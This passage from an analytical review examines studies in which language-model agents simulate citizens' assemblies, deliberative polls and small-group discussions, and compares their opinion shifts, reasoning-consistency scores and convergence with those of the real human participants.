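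Each simulated shift was sorted into one of four categories based on how it compared with the human shift. Suppose people's average answer falls by half a point. A simulated fall of about the same size is a match, a fall of three points is an overshoot, a rise is a reversal, and almost no movement is rigidity.

The most striking results concern hostility to the other party. Participants rated five statements about "those people", which they understood from context to mean their political opponents. A negative shift is supposed to mean less hostility.

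| | Number of people or personas | Average shift | 95% confidence interval | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 431–464 per statement | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 | +0.41 to +0.59 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 | −1.43 to −1.29 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 | −1.19 to −0.89 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 | −1.56 to −1.29 | Overshoot |
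| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 | −0.01 to +0.05 | Rigidity |

Wali and Tayyab conclude that three of the models exaggerate the human effect by five to seven times. This estimate is very likely too high because of how they averaged ratings of five statements about the other side. Four of the statements are hostile, such as "They are not thinking clearly." The fifth grants that the other side has good reasons, even if better ones exist, so a higher rating means less hostility. They note this difference but average all five ratings without reversing the fifth.

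People moved a full point in the friendly direction on the fifth statement, but the average counts this as added hostility. Reversing that statement's sign makes the human shift −0.62, three times as large as before. Gemini's shift becomes −1.31, which is about twice the human shift instead of about 6.5 times. The paper does not report results for each statement for Claude or Llama, but their multiples would probably shrink by a similar amount, since the human shift they are divided by has tripled. GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from people, at +0.53.

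The models' starting ratings also matter. On the four hostile statements, people's average rating fell from 6.80 to 6.28. Gemini started close to them at 6.63 but ended far below at 4.96. GPT-5.1 started much too low at 5.48 but ended at 6.13, almost where people finished. GPT-5.1 has worse dynamic fidelity than Gemini because it moved in the wrong direction, but it would have been the better choice for someone who wanted only the final opinions. GPT-5.1 did not reproduce people's initial opinions on these statements, although Wali and Tayyab describe it as reproducing opinions before deliberation.

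The phrase "those people" may have caused a separate problem. Human participants read it in the middle of a long political survey. The model received one question at a time, so it was unclear whom the phrase meant, and adding the briefing before the question introduced many more possibilities. The problem is worst for the 200 independents, who have no opposing party, and GPT-5.1's reversal was largest among them (+0.69, compared with +0.37 for Democrats and +0.41 for Republicans).

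When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party and left out the independents, the shifts were much smaller. GPT-5.1 still reversed, but by only 0.24, and Gemini's fall shrank from 1.36 to 0.34. When they asked personas about their own party, hostility fell by 1.09 in GPT-5.1 and rose by 0.42 in Gemini, but they report no human answers to that question for comparison.

They take these contrasts as evidence of "self-sycophancy", their term for models falling back on stereotypes of partisans instead of working through the briefing. They add that behavior alone can't distinguish self-sycophancy from associations learned in training. A stereotype might well be involved, since briefings about irrelevant subjects such as pasta and chess did not produce GPT-5.1's reversal. But the category changes with the wording of the question, so it depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

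GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions than on statements about opponents. It moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of the 47 policy questions and four of the five statements. Its average policy shift was also within 0.04 points of the human one, although an average over so many issues is weak evidence of a match.

Individual changes among GPT-5.1's personas were far smaller than people's. On the policy questions, about one in seven human answers moved by five points or more, while practically none of the personas' answers did. Even allowing for noise in the human answers, the personas evidently lacked the occasional large changes of mind that contribute to a real poll's result.

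### Attempts to fix the simulation

Wali and Tayyab tried four changes to the procedure, which they describe as exploratory. One added three rounds of discussion, in which each agent saw what other agents had said before it answered. With discussion, GPT-5.1 reversed on one hostility statement instead of four, and its average shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17. But discussion worsened Gemini's overshoot, from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift by the uncorrected measure.

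The other three changes applied only to Gemini, which had originally reversed on two of the five statements. Asking it to reason step by step before answering and placing the persona ahead of the briefing each removed both reversals, but the overshoot stayed at 5.6 to 5.7 times. Removing the party label left one reversal and reduced the overshoot to 4.3 times. Correcting the fifth statement would lower all of these multiples but would not change the main finding that no adjustment fixed both the direction and the size, and that discussion helped one model while making another worse.

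With only five statements, one more or one fewer reversal changes the rate by 20 percentage points, so these comparisons are rough. They still suggest that a procedure tuned on one model may not carry over to the next.

### The agents did not receive what the people received

The obvious objection to both studies is that the people and the agents went through different things. The Shin-Kori panel studied for a month and spent three days with experts and moderators. The agents received two one-paragraph summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and had three turns to speak. In the American study, the personas were given a document in place of the weekend that participants spent in Dallas.

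Jang and colleagues accept that their discussion was more limited than the real one, but say it tests whether agents reproduce the effect of the session as a whole. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the difference in treatment may explain some of the gap, but say their run with discussion partly addresses this.

How much this objection matters depends on what the simulation is for. A government that wants a cheap forecast of a forum needs to know what the participants will conclude, whether or not the treatments were equal, and the simulated Shin-Kori panels would have given it the wrong answer. The objection is much stronger if the question is whether agents respond to information as people do, because nobody in either study gave the short materials to people.

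In the New Haven poll, the briefing alone apparently changed nobody's opinion. If the 2019 briefing alone would also have left Americans' opinions unchanged, then DeepSeek V3's rigidity was correct and the other four models' shifts were errors.

GPT-5.1's reversal is harder to judge. Wali and Tayyab cite a study of 10,100 people and 52 issues that found almost no cases in which information backfired. But that study concerned factual beliefs, and people may warm to their opponents mainly by meeting them. Only reading the other side's arguments might leave them colder. Overshoot is harder to explain this way, because one would expect a weaker treatment to have a smaller effect.

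A real meeting also contains details that no summary would include. Kim and Yim found many calls to protect or compensate local residents in the Shin-Kori panel's final survey, although the study materials had barely raised the subject. They trace this to a presentation by the side arguing for a halt, given just before members answered. The link is plausible, but it is a guess because there was no comparison group. If it is right, the survey answers partly reflected which side spoke last.

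### Which models the studies tested

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, but both studies mostly used models without this step. Jang and colleagues switched it off for all six of their models, which they ran between August and October 2026. Most of the six are small or inexpensive versions within their model families. Wali and Tayyab ran five models in December 2025 and January 2026. They disabled reasoning in GPT-5.1 and left extended thinking off in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other three models had no such setting. In the main test, a model could reply with little more than a single number.

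The results therefore don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, or any model given time to think, as those models usually are. Such a model might do considerably better.

The limited evidence on whether newer models or step-by-step reasoning help isn't encouraging. GPT-6-sol was no closer to Korean public opinion than the much older GPT-4.1-mini (their average gaps were 31 and 30 points, respectively), and it finished further from the Shin-Kori panel. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step corrected the direction of its errors, but it still moved too far. However, that model is old, and prompting it to reason is a weak substitute for testing a model trained to do so.

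## Do simulated citizens' assemblies reason as real ones do?

Jang and colleagues judged simulated panels by which side the agents ended up on. Scholars of citizens' assemblies often care more about whether members' policy choices fit the reasons they accept, which some measure with the Deliberative Reason Index. In a 2026 benchmark, groups of language-model agents scored about as well as people on discussion quality but gained less than a third as much on the index. But most of the groups were copies of a single model, so the benchmark is weak evidence about simulations that give each agent a persona.

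### How the index works

The index assumes that people can deliberate well and still disagree, but that they should come to share an understanding of which considerations matter and what follows from them. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measure this with a survey in which members of a forum rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue and then rank a shorter list of policies. In one of their cases, a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, considered what to do about a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Members rated statements about issues such as whether erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs, and ranked five options, from paving the road to closing it.

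The researchers then calculate two rank correlations for every pair of members, one for the statements and one for the policies. A rank correlation is 1 if two people put things in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. If two members have a correlation of 0.8 on the statements but only 0.2 on the policies, the gap of 0.6 suggests that something besides the listed considerations is influencing at least one of them. If they disagree equally about both, the gap is zero and they count as perfectly consistent.

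Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives this formula:

$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho_s(C_i,C_j) - \rho_s(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

$C_i$ is member $i$'s ratings of the considerations, $P_i$ is that member's policy ranking, $\rho_s$ is the rank correlation, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. The index is therefore one minus twice the average gap. For example, three people form three pairs. If their gaps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.3 and the index is 0.4. If the gaps after discussion are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average falls to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.6.

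Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the lower limit is wrong for small groups. A pair's gap can be as large as 2, and the index falls below −1 whenever the average gap exceeds 1. Suppose five agents give identical ratings, but two of them rank the policies in exactly the reverse order of the other three. Six of the ten pairs then have a gap of 2, so the average gap is 1.2 and the index is −1.4. The lower limit is −3 for two people and approaches −1 as the group grows. The error doesn't affect the results below, since none are close to these values.

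Comparing scores across studies is riskier because the surveys differ between forums and researchers use more than one formula. The software package *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) can compute the index with either the original or an adjusted formula, and uses the adjusted one by default.

### What raised the index in real forums

Niemeyer and colleagues computed the index for 19 real forums, two of which brought together stakeholders instead of ordinary citizens. It rose in 16 of them. Taking part in a forum raised it by 0.113 on average. In the Queensland jury it rose unusually far, from −0.07 to 0.49. At the start, the jury's 12 members agreed about many considerations but ranked the options very differently, a disagreement Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading claims by both developers and environmentalists.

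Group building at the start of the forum helped most. Niemeyer and colleagues graded it on a five-level scale, and each further level was associated with an index about 0.076 higher. At level three, organizers tell the members the rules for good discussion, while at level four the members write their own. Surprisingly, longer forums did not do better.

There is some evidence that deliberation itself caused the rise. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, two groups that deliberated improved substantially, while a control group that only answered the surveys did not. Niemeyer and colleagues also argue that peer pressure should lower the index, because people who give in to it change their rankings without changing their minds about the considerations. They could not fully separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the information members received, which can also raise the index.

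So the index probably responds to deliberation. It is less clear that a higher index means better reasoning, because Niemeyer and colleagues had no independent measure of reasoning to compare it with. In one of their forums, the most committed climate skeptics left once they realized that their views would not prevail, and the index then rose. The remaining members may have reasoned better without them, but removing people whose answers fit poorly with everyone else's raises the index even if no one else's answers change.

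### Five agents and twelve topics

Flechtner draws mainly on a benchmark first published as *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (Flechtner, 2026). Five agents answered the survey, discussed the topic for two rounds and answered again. The twelve topics came from real assemblies, and Flechtner had survey answers from 407 of their human members. Flechtner tested 11 configurations of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, some with step-by-step reasoning. Two of the configurations were mixed groups in which each agent ran on a model from a different family. These were leading models in late 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones.

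Each configuration went through every topic under three treatments. In the first, the agents answered both surveys without discussion. In the second, they received only a basic prompt to deliberate. In the third, they received a detailed prompt to give reasons, consider other perspectives, aim at the common good and avoid premature consensus. With five repetitions, this makes 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included a discussion.

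Flechtner proposes three necessary but not sufficient conditions for claiming that a group deliberates: its discussion must be of good quality, its index must rise, and its members must start with diverse views. These conditions are too strict for a single group, since they would imply that three of the 19 human forums did not deliberate, but they are more reasonable for averages over many groups.

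A program called AQuA scored the quality of discussion from 0 to 4. It automates the Discourse Quality Index, which rates contributions to a debate on criteria such as whether speakers justify their positions and respect others. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two members' survey answers, and this distance has no natural unit. In the table, the simulated discourse score covers both prompts, and the other simulated figures are for the detailed prompt.

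| | Real forums | Simulated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Change in the index | +0.099 | +0.029 |
| Diversity at the start | 18.78 | 6.51 |
| Change in diversity | −1.21 | +0.26 |

The difference in discourse quality is only about a tenth of the standard deviation of the human scores. Those scores came from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, not from the twelve assemblies, so this compares the general manner of discussion. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) point out that the Discourse Quality Index, the scheme underlying the scores, omits sincerity and the substantive quality of arguments.

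Good scores can mislead, apparently because a discussion can score about as well as a human one with very little disagreement. Flechtner found in the transcripts that agents rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually elaborating parts of a position they shared.

### How solid is the difference in the index?

Flechtner's table and text appear to conflict over whether the rise of 0.029 is still significant after correction for multiple tests. When a researcher tests more effects, more of them will look significant by chance, so Holm's method raises the p-values to compensate. The corrected p-value in the table is 0.015, below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Flechtner writes that the pooled effect "does not survive Holm correction at the topic level".

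Most plausibly, the average effect over all twelve topics remains significant after correction, but the effects on individual topics don't. Flechtner's list of limitations describes the results this way, as does *Can LLMs deliberate?*, an abstract about the same benchmark. With the basic prompt, even the average rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero (corrected p = 0.158).

The average depends largely on one topic. The largest gain, about 0.24, came from a question about an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia. If all twelve topics count equally, Fremantle contributes about 0.02 of the 0.029 average gain, and the other eleven gained about 0.01 on average. This is presumably why the confidence interval, which Flechtner calculated by resampling the topics, runs from −0.004 to 0.076. The detailed prompt seems to have helped on these twelve topics, but it might not help on others.

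Flechtner also infers that agents do better on practical questions than on ethically contested ones, because the agents' index fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging in Uppsala. This pattern rests on the topic-level effects that were no longer significant after correction. It would be an important weakness if it held up, especially since the human groups in Uppsala did improve.

The human figure is uncertain too; its interval runs from 0.026 to 0.196 and overlaps the agents'. If the two averages were independent, their difference of 0.07 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could explain it. A topic-by-topic comparison might be more precise. The two figures also measure slightly different things. The agents' 0.029 is their gain relative to groups that had no discussion, while the human 0.099 is the whole change from the first survey to the second.

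### Near-copies in conversation

The gap in diversity is far too large for this kind of uncertainty to explain, but the design nearly guaranteed it. Agents in the main experiment had no personas. In single-model groups, all five agents received the same survey prompt, and Flechtner set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Five copies of a model will tend to give very similar answers under these conditions. The mixed groups are better evidence that models share a narrow range of views, because their diversity started at only about 9.5, half the human figure.

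The agents' diversity grew by 4% with the detailed prompt and 6% with the basic one, while human diversity shrank by about 6%. This reversal is also less striking than it looks, because the agents started out nearly identical and had little room to converge.

Near-copies may have little room to gain on the index either. If all participants give the same ratings and rankings, every gap is zero and the index is already 1. Flechtner suggests that models may start with the shared understanding that people have to build. If so, their starting score should be high and their gain small. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports changes in the index but not starting levels, so readers can't tell whether the agents started high and stayed there or started low and failed to improve.

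Other parts of the procedure may also have limited change. Before the second survey, the program reminded each agent of its earlier answers. The prompts contained no briefing material, and no experts took part. Each agent had two turns to speak, whereas members of a real assembly meet for days.

Longer human forums did not gain more than shorter ones, which partly answers the most obvious of these objections, that the agents' discussion was short. An objection about group building seems more promising. The detailed prompt gives the agents their rules, much as organizers do at level three of Niemeyer and colleagues' scale. Human groups tended to do better when members wrote the rules themselves, and researchers could easily have agents try this too.

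### Giving the agents different views

To test whether identical instructions were the cause, Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 discussions across three topics and two models. For each topic, an algorithm sorted the real members into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations. A language model described each cluster's viewpoint, and each of the five agents adopted one. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human 18.8, but the index did not improve, and its change of −0.058 was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.456).

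Flechtner then measured how much agreement had grown on considerations and on policies separately:

| Change in agreement | Real members | Agents with personas |
|---|---|---|
| On considerations | +0.077 | +0.066 |
| On policies | +0.104 | −0.008 |

Flechtner describes this as the reverse of the human pattern, with the agents adjusting their considerations to fit their policy preferences. The figures support a simpler reading, in which the agents came to agree about considerations almost as much as people did, but their policy rankings came no closer together.

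The instructions could explain that. Flechtner clustered people by considerations alone so that the agents would work out their own policy preferences. But the prompt for writing the personas asked which policies each viewpoint would support or oppose. Another prompt then told every agent to "adopt this viewpoint consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", so an agent that obeyed would keep its rankings whatever it heard.

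The simulated groups also gave unusual views too much weight. On Australian energy policy, the 29 real members fell into clusters of 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1, and each cluster got one agent, so three of the five agents represented only five of the 29 people. This may partly explain why the simulated groups started more divided than the real ones. The pilot is good evidence that adding diverse viewpoints is not enough by itself, but it can't show what agents would do if they were free to change their minds.

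### Models and people compared one at a time

Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) left out the group discussion. Flechtner reports that they gave the survey to 54 models and compared the answers with those of 526 people from 24 forums. The people averaged 0.34 on the index and the models 0.18, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. But only 23 of the models were consistently worse than people, and the other 31 were about equal to them on average. Newer models and those with step-by-step reasoning were not systematically better.

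Part of the human advantage comes from people answering after they had deliberated, while the models had seen no discussion. If deliberation added about 0.1, as it did in the other human data, people might have scored around 0.24 beforehand, much closer to the models' scores.

The scoring may also favor people. Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared each model's answers with those of the forum's participants, and people who have deliberated together should match one another in how they connect considerations to policies better than any outsider would. Scoring informed people who did not attend the forum would show how much of the gap between models and participants comes from the models being outsiders rather than machines.

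This study and Flechtner's are also not independent of the index's developers. Veri helped develop the index and was the first examiner of Flechtner's master's thesis. Flechtner and Kreia Umbelino work at ZDA, the democracy research center in Aarau, Switzerland, whose project description *Triage against the Machine* predicted that models might struggle to match human deliberative reasoning. None of this makes the results wrong, and Flechtner has released the benchmark's code, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the index would be valuable.

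### Consistency and good reasoning

The index does not depend on what a group concludes, so a simulated assembly could match a real one's score exactly and still recommend the opposite policy. Anyone who wants to forecast an assembly's recommendations has to compare the simulated and real recommendations separately.

A high score doesn't require good reasoning either. In an assembly split between two parties, every member could repeat their party's claims and rank the policies as their party does, without thinking about the issue. Both correlations would then be 1 between members of the same party. If one party's rankings of claims and policies were the exact reverse of the other's, both correlations would be −1 between members of opposite parties. Every gap would be zero, so the index would be 1.

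Niemeyer and colleagues expect party-line thinking to lower the index in practice, because opponents often share concerns that their policy choices don't reflect. They found this in Queensland before the jury met. But a survey can detect shared concerns only if it includes statements about them. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, warns that missing considerations can distort the result and that the method lacks standardization.

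A comparison with chance would at least help with groups of near-copies. Umbelino and Veri's software includes a test of whether the link between considerations and policies is stronger than chance. Such a test can shuffle the policy rankings among the members many times and recompute the index each time. In a group of near-copies, shuffling changes almost nothing, so a high score would not stand out from chance. The two-party assembly would still pass, because shuffling would break the match between each party's considerations and its policy rankings.

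Flechtner's argument is strongest as a warning about what people infer from a good transcript. A city that replaced its assembly with five copies of a chatbot would probably get a polite, well-argued discussion of a single point of view. Flechtner accepts using models to summarize information or translate for human members, but objects to treating them as deliberators. The burden of proof is plausibly on anyone who wants to use a simulation as a deliberator.

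Advocates of simulation can accept all this and reply that nobody should build a simulated assembly that way. To make the reply convincing, they would need to run groups whose personas match the real members in proportion, give the agents the same briefing, and let them change their minds. If these agents came to share considerations as people do but still did not align their policy rankings, instructions to be consistent could no longer explain the failure.

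## Do simulated small groups converge as the people they copy did?

In the two largest comparisons so far, simulated groups mostly ended in more agreement than the human groups they copied. Both comparisons used recorded discussions among a few people, where researchers know what each person read and what they thought before and after. Researchers can therefore create one agent per participant, start it from that person's actual opinion and give it the same task. The main objection to the Shin-Kori and America in One Room simulations, that the agents received far less than the people did, is much weaker here.

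### One agent for each participant

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded discussions among 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group considered one of 107 statements on which Americans disagree, such as "Angels are real" or "Euthanasia can be justified". Everyone first rated the statement privately from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and explained why. They then met the other three members one at a time. In each round, both partners wrote a short public post, like a tweet, and chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone rated the statement privately again. The session took 25 to 30 minutes.

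Each agent received its human counterpart's demographics, first rating, explanation and first post. Chuang and colleagues tested the agents in two ways. In next-message prediction, an agent sees everything the people wrote up to that point and produces only the next message. In a full simulation, the agents continue the discussion after the first posts, reading only what they and the other agents have written.

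Errors were consistently larger in the full simulation than in next-message prediction. In next-message prediction, an agent that drifts from its counterpart's views returns to the real conversation on the next turn. In a full simulation, the other agents respond to the drift, and it becomes part of the history that every agent reads. Simulating a forum that has not happened yet requires the full simulation, so the results below all come from it.

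### Three kinds of error

Let $x_i$ and $x_i'$ be person $i$'s ratings before and after the discussion, and let $s_g$ and $s_g'$ be the standard deviations of the ratings in group $g$. A hat marks the simulated version. In slightly simplified form, the three errors are

$$E_{\text{opinion}} = \text{mean over } i \text{ of } |\hat{x}_i' - x_i'|$$

$$E_{\text{update}} = \text{mean over } i \text{ of } |(\hat{x}_i' - \hat{x}_i) - (x_i' - x_i)|$$

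$$E_{\text{convergence}} = \text{mean over } g \text{ of } |(\hat{s}_g' - \hat{s}_g) - (s_g' - s_g)|$$

Opinion error is the distance between the agent's final rating and the person's. Update error compares how far each moved, and convergence error compares how much the spread of opinion changed in the simulated and real groups.

For private ratings, the opinion error and the update error are nearly always equal, because every agent starts from its counterpart's rating. If a person moves from 2 to 3 and the agent moves from 2 to 5, for example, both errors are 2. Chuang and colleagues report that models with a low opinion error also have a low update error, but that correlation mostly results from the study's design.

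Convergence error can be large even when the simulation matches the average change in spread. Suppose the spread falls by 0.5 in one human group and rises by 0.3 in another, for an average change of −0.1. A simulation that swaps these changes between the two groups has the same average but a convergence error of 0.8.

### What fine-tuning repaired

The human groups converged very little. The standard deviation of their private ratings fell by 0.10 on average, or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Luskin and colleagues found a similarly small fall of 0.013 in deliberative polls. The discussion may not account for all of the 0.10, since the control groups' answers in Goyal and colleagues' polls also grew less varied just from answering twice.

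Groups of agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, converged more than three times as much as the human groups, with their spread falling by 0.34. Chuang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on about 17,000 messages that people had written in other groups. After fine-tuning, the spread fell by 0.06, slightly less than in the human groups.

They repeated the exercise with two other small models and with topics that were not in the training data. The table gives the change in the spread of private ratings. For people, the change was −0.10 in the held-out groups on familiar topics and −0.08 on the new topics.

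| | Familiar topics, untuned | Familiar topics, fine-tuned | New topics, untuned | New topics, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.58 | −0.08 | −0.67 | −0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.48 | −0.22 | −0.62 | −0.20 |

In one discussion about news coverage, for example, the real participant distrusted mainstream outlets at the start and still did in the last round. The untuned agent went from 1 to 6 on the scale after "a change of heart", while the fine-tuned agent stayed at 1.

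Fine-tuning improved the match to individual groups much less than the match to the average. Llama's private update error fell from 1.73 points to 0.90, which is still large on a six-point scale. Its convergence error fell from 0.80 to 0.56, which is still more than five times the average human change. So the fine-tuned groups converged about as much as the human groups on average, but a simulated group often converged by a different amount than the group it copied. Some of that error is noise that no simulator could remove, because a single changed answer in a group of four can shift the spread considerably. The human groups did not repeat their discussions, so the amount of noise is unknown.

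Fine-tuning also helped less on new topics, where fine-tuned Qwen still converged almost four times as much as people. This matters for forecasting, since a forum's topic will often be missing from the training data. The test groups were also not entirely held out, because Chuang and colleagues checked the model against examples from them to decide when to stop training. This may have made the results look slightly better, but the effect is probably small because there were only a few stopping points to choose from.

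Even without tuning, not every model converged more than people did. On new topics, the spread of opinion in Llama's public posts fell by 0.10, compared with 0.11 for people.

### A formula as a competitor

Chuang and colleagues also compared the agents with a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In their version, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their own current opinion and their partner's:

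$$x_i(t+1) = \alpha\, x_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\, x_j(t)$$

They chose the weight $\alpha$ that best predicted people's later ratings in the training groups. For private opinions, $\alpha$ was 0.92, so someone at 2 who talks to someone at 5 would move to about 2.2. After three rounds, that person would still give their original opinion almost 80% of the weight.

This formula did well on convergence error in the full simulation, although it uses no information about the topic and generates no text. On average, however, it produced too much convergence, reducing the spread of public opinions by 0.37, compared with 0.08 for people and 0.18 for untuned Llama. Both results can hold if the formula errs by a similar amount in every group, while the language model adds random movement that makes convergence far too high in some groups and far too low in others.

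The formula was also cruder than necessary. As Chuang and colleagues define it, each person keeps averaging with their first partner, but the real participants changed partners every round. A simulator that can't clearly outperform this version has captured little about which groups converge.

### Groups with a right answer

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested convergence on the Wason card task, a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The correct choice is every vowel and every odd number, but most people get it wrong.

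The human data came from 500 groups that had discussed the puzzle in a text chat. Shao used 400 of them to set up the simulation and held back 100 for the test. Shao preregistered the test, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Each agent started from the answer one real participant had given before the discussion, was told to defend it, and was reminded of it on every turn. The agents ran on one DeepSeek model in two modes, an ordinary chat mode and a mode that reasons before replying.

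Full consensus means every member ends with exactly the same cards. In the 45 human groups where everyone spoke, 51.1% reached it. Simulations of the same groups reached it 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Simulations with Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from another company, reached it in 65.7% of all 100 groups.

Some of this agreement arose because the agents were better at the puzzle than the people they were simulating. The share of people with the correct answer rose from 11% to 33% over the discussion, while for agents it rose from 11% to 58% in chat mode and 85% in reasoning mode. But this can't explain all of the agreement, because chat-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer in 32% of cases, compared with 13% of the human groups, and agreement stayed high when Shao reworded the puzzle to hide its familiar solution.

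### How often did the human groups agree?

The human rate of consensus depends heavily on how one counts people who said nothing or never submitted a final answer:

| Scoring rule | Human groups | Full consensus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts, using their last recorded selection | 100 | 24.0 |
| Only submitted answers count | 98 | 52.0 |
| Only people who posted a message count | 100 | 57.0 |
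| Everyone counts, but only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51.1 |

About a fifth of the participants never posted. If one of them picked different cards at the start and then stopped taking part, the first rule counts the group as disagreeing even if everyone else settled on one answer. The agents could also pass, but only 0.2% of them stayed silent throughout, and the program made each one give a final answer.

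Shao's preregistered test, which used the first rule, found gaps between agents and people of 62 percentage points in chat mode and 72 points in reasoning mode. Shao adopted two fairer comparisons only after seeing the held-out results. The first used the 45 groups where everyone spoke and found gaps of 34 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 49) in chat mode and 44 points (30 to 59) in reasoning mode. The second used submitted answers and found almost identical gaps.

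These choices were made after seeing the results, which is usually a reason for suspicion, but they shrank the gap by nearly half in chat mode and by more than a third in reasoning mode. A more serious limit is that the 45 groups were small, averaging 3.2 members compared with 4.4 in the others, so the gap might differ in larger groups. The two fairer comparisons match closely, but they don't independently confirm each other because they share the same simulations and many of the same groups.

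### Why simulated groups agree too much

One likely reason is that agents follow their partners too readily. Chuang and colleagues found that people tended to move toward their first partner's position and that untuned agents did so more strongly.

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found much the same with 12 models playing 341 people. The real participants had rated statements about immigration and fuel, seen other people's ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. Proma and colleagues correlated each revision with the gap between the person's first rating and their peers' average. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly for eight. People also changed their ratings less overall than the agents did, which suggests that the higher correlations don't only reflect agents having fewer other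 reasons to change.

Agents also seem to give up their starting opinions easily. When Chuang and colleagues removed the first rating and first post from the memory of GPT-4o-mini agents, the spread of private opinion fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. In Shao's chat mode, telling agents to defend their first answer reduced full consensus from 98.7% to 81.7%. Reminding them of that answer on every turn did not reduce it further.

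He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, fitted DeGroot's model to discussions among five agents running on the same language model to estimate how much weight agents give their own opinions. Depending on the language model, agents gave their own previous opinion an average weight of 0.14 to 0.34. Weighting all five opinions equally would give 0.20. The figure for people in DEBATE, 0.92, is far higher, but the comparison is very rough. People there had one partner at a time, while the agents had four and were discussing an invented person called Noah, about whom nobody has reason to hold a firm view.

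He and colleagues also fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which adds a constant pull back toward each agent's first opinion. That pull had only 2% to 18% of the weight, but they had no human group to compare it with.

A third cause is that the agents usually share one underlying model with its own biases. According to *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the majority position after the agents' discussion usually matches the answer the model gives when asked directly. Mixing models may weaken this effect. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups that combined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o converged more slowly than groups using only one of them.

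These tendencies vary greatly between models. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had groups of ten agents discuss electric-vehicle subsidies for 20 rounds. Opinions ran from −1 to 1, with a starting standard deviation of 0.47. The standard deviation fell to 0.34 with GPT-4.1 and to 0.12 with the newer GPT-5.6-sol. Among Anthropic's models, the newer one converged less, with the standard deviation falling to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only to 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5. So newer models do not consistently converge more or less than older ones.

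With Claude Opus 5, the spread fell to 0.16 with discussion and 0.14 without it, which suggests that the agents were drifting toward the model's default view rather than persuading one another. But when the personas were firmly committed to a side, none of the Opus agents switched sides on their own, while 40% did in discussion. Drift and persuasion can therefore both occur in the same model.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had no human groups for comparison, so their results can't show which of these models converge too much. DEBATE and Shao's study included them, but neither tested the strongest models of late 2026.

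### Why Flechtner's agents moved apart

Flechtner's simulated assemblies grew slightly more diverse during discussion, which seems to contradict the results above. But most of those agents started out nearly identical, whereas the agents in DEBATE and in Shao's study started with real people's disagreements. Only one of Shao's 100 groups was unanimous at the start.

The measures differ too. Flechtner's measure covers dozens of statements and policy rankings, whereas Chuang and colleagues used a single rating and Shao checked only whether the final answers were identical. Members of a group can agree on one question while their views diverge on related ones.

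Flechtner's pilot with diverse personas is a closer comparison. Those agents' policy rankings did not converge, possibly because the agents were instructed to keep to their viewpoint. Shao's agents had a similar instruction and converged anyway, perhaps because their task was a puzzle with a correct answer they could converge on.

Shao has a little evidence that the task matters. In a classroom discussion, 20 students in five groups considered the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those who had been through a job search and those who had not were clearly divided at first, but discussion and reading closed most of the divide. Simulated students closed only about a third as much, except when Shao reminded them of their starting views on every turn, which oddly brought them closer to the human result. With so few students and one run per condition, the study shows only that simulated groups can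 also converge too little.

### What half an hour of chat leaves out

Neither set of groups closely resembles a public forum. Participants in DEBATE had no briefing, experts or moderator, and they talked in pairs for a few minutes at a time. They earned about $10 an hour, and their conclusions had no consequences. The Wason groups were solving a puzzle, which involves no conflict of values.

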